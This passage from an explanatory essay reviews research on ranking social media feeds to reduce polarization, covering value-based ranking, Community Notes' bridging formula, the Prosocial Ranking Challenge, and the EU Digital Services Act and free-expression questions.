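The most direct change is to rank posts by users' own judgements. Milli and colleagues re-ranked people's tweets this way, scoring a tweet 1 if the user wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not. The resulting feed was calmer than Twitter's, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, so it could strengthen an echo chamber. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the two feeds.

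By contrast, the 2022 audit of Facebook found that ranking by stated preferences reduced exposure to people of the reader's own race or religion. People may favour their own race on impulse but their own party on reflection, in which case asking them to reflect would correct the racial bias but not the partisan one.

Milli and colleagues got better results by changing how the simulation broke ties. Tweets could receive only three possible scores, so many tied, and the original simulation chose between them at random. When tied tweets were instead ranked by hostility towards the other side, least hostile first, the feed contained much less hostility without showing readers more from their own side. Users' stated preferences still came first, so a hostile tweet that a reader said they wanted would rank above a civil one they were indifferent to.

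### Letting users choose the values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) lets users decide what the ranking score rewards. A language model, GPT-4o, rates how strongly each post expresses each of Schwartz's 19 basic values, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings.

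Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbour's fundraiser that rates 5 for caring and 0 for wealth scores 5. A post about a millionaire's donation that rates 5 for caring and 4 for wealth scores 3.

GPT-4o's ratings were about as reliable as one person's. On 4,562 posts that people had already labelled, its ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average, while an individual labeller's differed from the other labellers' by 1.07 points.

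In the first of two experiments, 141 people compared X's ordering of the posts in their feeds with an ordering based on one value they held strongly. They identified the value-based feed 76 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves. They recognized the feed they had designed 73 per cent of the time if they had changed one weight, and about 62 per cent if they had changed more. Among those who could change all 19 weights, the new order of posts had almost nothing in common with X's.

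People can therefore steer a feed by its values, but neither experiment measured whether they were happier, better informed or less hostile after using such a feed. As a side effect, nearly all values became more prominent in the new feeds, because a post that expresses no values scores zero. This looks worrying in light of the PRIME account. A holiday photo may move down the feed while a furious post about injustice moves up, so users who choose admirable values could end up seeing more moral outrage.

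### Limiting PRIME content

In their 2023 paper on social learning, Brady and his colleagues proposed "bounded diversification", in which the algorithm would limit how much it amplifies PRIME information and show a more diverse set of posts instead. Users would still see prestigious people and moral arguments, but at closer to their normal frequency.

In the earlier example, outrage made up 5 per cent of posts, got four times the usual exposure and filled 17 per cent of the feed. Limiting its exposure to one and a half times the usual level would reduce its share to about 7 per cent.

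The limit is meant to give people an accurate sense of how common hostile content is, rather than to suppress it as far as possible. In the simulated network, a bridging algorithm left people underestimating how common some of that content was. To set the limit, a company would need to know the true share of each kind of post, which changes with the news. It would also need to decide how to treat justified alarm, since a warning about a dangerous medicine can be as moral and emotional as a smear against a politician. The "diversified extremity" feed on Bluesky, which limited extreme and prolific accounts, is the closest thing to a field test and had encouraging results.

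### How Community Notes measures agreement

Bridging rewards approval from people who usually disagree. The best-known working example, Community Notes, selects notes rather than ranking posts. Twitter launched it in 2021 as Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and software then decides which notes to show everyone. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have adopted or piloted the model.

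At first, Birdwatch selected a note if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful". A large enough group could therefore push through a note that only its own side liked. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method with which Twitter replaced this rule. It predicts every rating as a sum:

predicted rating = average + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

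The average reflects how readily people call notes helpful in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this rater is. The rater's and the note's viewpoints are positions on a scale centered on zero, so their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The software adjusts all the terms until the predictions fit the actual ratings, with 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, without being given anyone's politics.

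The note term is what remains after the software has accounted for generosity and shared viewpoints. The software scores a note by this term alone and publishes the note if the term is at least 0.40. In this invented example, the average is 0.3, everyone is equally generous, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1.

| | "Helpful" ratings from the left | "Helpful" ratings from the right | Overall | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
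|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the prediction for a left-leaning rater is 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1, and for a right-leaning rater it is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Both match the ratings. A simple vote would treat the two notes the same, but only note B is published under the formula.

The formula needs another rule for notes that only one side has rated. Suppose ten left-leaning people call a note helpful and nobody else rates it. Their ratings are 0.7 above average, either because the note is good or because it suits their politics, and the data can't show which. The software therefore penalizes large terms, and it penalizes the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint terms. Here it attributes almost 0.6 to shared politics and only about 0.1 to the note, which stays unpublished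 until people on the other side also rate it helpful.

According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X has since added models for particular topics and groups and now requires a note's viewpoint to be within 0.5 of the centre. The publication rule still uses the note term.

Twitter's surveys suggest that the method chooses useful notes. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the formula were 41 per cent less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. People who saw notes chosen by the old 84 per cent rule were 22 per cent less likely to agree. In a larger survey the following April, with different notes, the formula's notes reduced agreement by 26 per cent. Wojcik and colleagues worked at Twitter, so independent evidence would be useful.

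The main danger is that the formula measures agreement rather than truth. If one side holds a false belief and rejects every correction, an accurate note will look as partisan as note A. The formula therefore works worst where people disagree most about the facts.

### Slow notes and missing notes

Requiring agreement delays notes. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that half of the notes that became helpful did so within 6.2 hours of being written. The median wait from the original post to its first helpful note was 15.3 hours. Arora and colleagues cite a median of 18.1 hours from another study, and report that half of a post's reposts typically happen within 6.25 hours. If the number of remaining reposts kept halving at that rate, about 87 per cent of all reposts would come before a note that appeared after 18.1 hours.

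Most Community Notes on X never appear. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) examined 437,396 notes from November 2022 to July 2024. X displayed only 10 per cent of them, and 30 per cent of those later disappeared. Coverage also differs by language. *Community Notes* (2025) compares languages with more than 1,000 notes. An average of 10.9 per cent of notes reached helpful status, but only 5.8 per cent of Polish notes did.

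Disagreement is only one reason why notes don't reach a verdict. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025), a study of notes on health, found that 87.9 per cent of them never got enough votes for one. Some of these notes may be poor, redundant or unnecessary, so the figure doesn't mean that the same share of misleading health posts went uncorrected.

The shortage of raters may be getting worse. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that the share of notes rated helpful had broadly declined since May 2024. *Fact-check?* (2026) analysed the data that X released on 1 October 2026, which showed that contributors had already written about 877,000 notes in 2026, compared with 810,000 in all of 2025. The average number of ratings per note fell from about 83 to 50, partly because the newer notes had had less time to collect ratings.

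X now lets AI systems write notes, which increases the number of notes, but people still have to rate them. Arora and colleagues suggest reusing notes that people have already approved. They searched Bluesky for 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X and found 140 of them. Nearly half of the matching Bluesky posts appeared after the note was ready, so a correction could have accompanied them from the start. Their automatic system for matching notes to posts was right about 73 per cent of the time, which is not accurate enough for use without human checks.

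### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test so far of alternative feed rankings. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, X or Reddit on desktop computers. The researchers chose three of the five rankers through a competition and selected the other two themselves.

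A browser extension sent the posts at the top of each feed to the researchers' server, which rearranged, removed or added posts before the user saw them. The server returned the control group's posts unchanged but with the same half-second delay, so differences in speed could not explain the results.

| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
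| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that broke party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources with varied politics, matched to the user's interests | −0.044 SD |

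The researchers had planned to combine all five rankers in their main analysis.

| Outcome | Combined effect |
|---|---|
| Affective polarization | −0.027 SD |
| Gap in warmth between own party and the other | −1.5 degrees |
| Trust in other people, on a 100-point scale | +1.7 points |
| Experiences on the platforms | −0.038 SD |
| Time on Facebook | −22 seconds a day |
| Time on Reddit | −12 seconds a day |
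| Time on X | +19 seconds a day |

The index of experiences covers meaningful connections, learning something useful, and seeing things that upset the user or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes caused most of the decline. Both inserted posts from accounts that users did not follow, perhaps in place of posts they valued.

The experiment found no significant effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Even Add News, which the researchers had designed to improve knowledge, did not improve it. The rankers also did not change how much violence people thought the other party supported. This outcome was the closest to norm misperception, so the experiment provides little evidence that a calmer feed corrected false beliefs about opponents.

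Polarization fell both because participants became warmer towards the other party and because they became cooler towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare the 1.5-degree fall with the 2.1-degree effect in the earlier experiment on X that hid hostile posts. The two figures are not equivalent, because the 2.1 degrees is the change in warmth towards the other party alone.

An effect this small could be due to chance. The researchers had ten primary outcomes and report the effect on polarization as significant at the 5 per cent level. If the rankers had no effect on anything and the outcomes were independent, there would still be about a 40 per cent chance of at least one outcome reaching that level. All five rankers' estimates pointed towards less polarization. This is reassuring, but less so than the same result from five separate experiments, because the rankers shared a control group.

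Only 3,739 participants, or 40 per cent, completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that dropout differed between groups, so dropout probably did not create the effect, but it makes the estimate less precise. Some treatments also ran for less than six months. Diverse Approval started on 5 October on X and Reddit and on 21 October on Facebook, and the final survey began on 10 January.

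However, the experiment may understate the effect these rankings could have. The extension could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Like other experiments on individual users, it also gave creators no reason to write differently. Stray and colleagues expect the true effect to be larger for both reasons, which is plausible but untested.

Social goals and users' own goals also pulled apart here, since polarization fell while users' reports of their experience got slightly worse.

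### Extra terms or limits

Lerman argues that some values, such as stable preferences and diversity of information, "require placing limits on optimization itself". In her view, a company can't protect these values by adding them to a score that still maximizes engagement, because the harm comes from feedback over time.

The distinction hardly matters for a single feed at a single moment. Suppose a feed has room for ten posts, and there are plenty of calm posts that each score 5. Two angry posts score 9, and eight other angry posts score 7. If the company subtracts 3 points for anger, the top two drop to 6 and still get in, while the other eight drop to 4 and lose their places to calm posts. A limit of two angry posts would produce the same feed.

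Now suppose a scandal adds 3 points of predicted engagement to every angry post. After the deduction, all ten score at least 7 and fill the feed. The limit would still allow only two. This supports Lerman's point about changing conditions, since a penalty that works on a quiet day may fail during an election. But the limit would also apply when people had good reason to be angry, such as after a massacre.

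The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tests Lerman's claim only indirectly. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic combined several qualities into a new score. Add News worked more like a quota, inserting news to make up as much as 15 per cent of the feed. The two reduced polarization by almost the same amount, so the experiment gives no reason to think that quotas work better, though it does suggest that changing a score can do some good. However, her argument is about feedback, and an experiment on individual users can't test most of that.

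Carroll and colleagues' simulation of changing preferences comes closer, because its penalty for shifting users' tastes was an extra term that worked. This result counts against Lerman's strongest wording. But the researchers knew how their simulated users' tastes worked, and a company would have to estimate this.

Her other claim, that transparency is not enough, fits the record of Community Notes. Anyone can reproduce its decisions using public code and data, as *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out, and *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reruns the main part of the scoring. This openness has not made the notes fast or common, but it has let outsiders measure the delays and the gaps in coverage, and so diagnose the system better than they can most feeds. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) calls the delay a "central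 caveat" of the system and has released four years of data so that others can work on it.

### What platforms stand to lose

Companies that sell advertising have reason to object to all of these changes, because people might spend less time on their sites. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, people did spend less time on Facebook and Reddit. The paper's title, which refers to reducing polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement", therefore overstates the result, although the losses were seconds a day.

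The increase on X is more surprising. If X had already found the ranking that kept people there longest, any change should have reduced the time they spent. Four of the five rankers appeared to increase it, while Diverse Approval reduced it. Stray and colleagues conclude that platforms can't all have reached the point where any social improvement must lose them business. That seems right, but 19 extra seconds on a desktop computer may not increase advertising revenue, and the effect might disappear if every user had the new feed.

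Competition makes voluntary change harder. Suppose two platforms would each lose 1 per cent of their viewing time if both reduced hostile posts, but a platform that did so alone would lose 4 per cent because some users would move to its rival. Each might accept a 1 per cent loss but not a 4 per cent one. If a law required both to make the change, each would lose only 1 per cent. Lerman similarly wants regulation to change the incentives that make misalignment the easiest course for platforms competing for attention.

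### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms responsible for the risks their design creates, but it does not specify what platforms must put in their ranking scores. Its main duties on ranking apply to the same platforms and search engines as its rules on researchers' access to data.

- **Article 34** requires them to assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health, children and people's well-being. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute.
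- **Article 35** requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Testing and adapting recommender systems is one of the measures it lists.
- **Article 38** requires at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking these rules.

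Articles 34 and 35 could support almost any of the changes described above, but it is hard to decide when a company has done enough. "Negative effects on civic discourse" is not a quantity, and a regulator who demanded proof of harm would have to rely on the same small, uncertain effects that researchers find. The Act does not specify whether a company must adopt a new ranking if it finds that the ranking reduces polarization by 0.03 SD but slightly worsens users' experience.

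The Commission has made more progress on compulsive use. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Act, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It said that TikTok had not adequately assessed the harm to users' well-being and suggested that the company change its recommender system, among other features. A preliminary finding lets the company reply before any ruling. In January 2026, the Commission extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to a Grok-based system.

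Compliance with Article 38 is easier to check, because it depends on whether a platform offers a feed without profiling. Facebook and Instagram had this option, but the apps returned people to the profiled feed after they had switched away from it. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, a Dutch court ruled that Meta had to make the option easy to find and remember when users chose it. Meta said it would appeal.

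The option that Article 38 requires may change little, even if it is well designed. Platforms do not have to make it the default, and many people never change a default. A feed that shows everyone the most popular posts would comply, although the MusicLab experiment showed that popularity can depend on early luck. When people on X switched to a chronological feed for seven weeks, their political opinions barely changed. Having a choice is valuable in itself, but it is a weak remedy for effects that have already altered whom users follow.

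### Free expression

Ranking a post lower leaves it on the platform, but when there are millions of posts a day, the author may not notice much difference from deletion. The objection to downranking is strongest when the ranking depends on what a post says. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite reports from members of minority groups that platforms had mistaken their posts about racism for hate speech. A ranker that penalizes moral outrage could also mistakenly penalize someone describing an assault. The researchers also warn that a government or company could use value-based ranking to force its own values on people.

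A related problem is that bridging can limit the reach of unpopular causes. In the United States in 1960, few opponents of interracial marriage would have approved of a post defending it, so a bridging algorithm would have given the post less reach than an uncontroversial one. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict constructive, not eliminate it. But their classifiers score posts on tone and appeal, so they could demote important arguments that many people at first find offensive.

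Defenders of these rankings can reply that any way of ordering posts reduces the reach of some of them. Engagement ranking already does this to calm posts, and a chronological feed does it to people who post rarely. This is a good answer to people who think current feeds are neutral, but a weaker one to people worried about government power, because a user who dislikes one company's ranking can try another platform, whereas a legal requirement would apply to every large one.

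In the United States, the Constitution limits such requirements. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own standards. A state can't override those choices just to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A law requiring bridging would probably face a serious challenge, while a company that chose to use bridging would have a strong claim to protection.

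The Court left open whether the same protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards about content. Pure engagement ranking might therefore be easier to regulate than ranking for social goals. California has tested part of this question with a 2024 law that bars platforms from giving children feeds based on their personal data or past behaviour unless a parent agrees. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of the law.

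Laws that widen users' choices without dictating what users see largely avoid the free-expression objection. But they leave part of the social problem unsolved, because a person who chooses a calm feed is still affected by neighbours, voters and politicians who chose an angry one.
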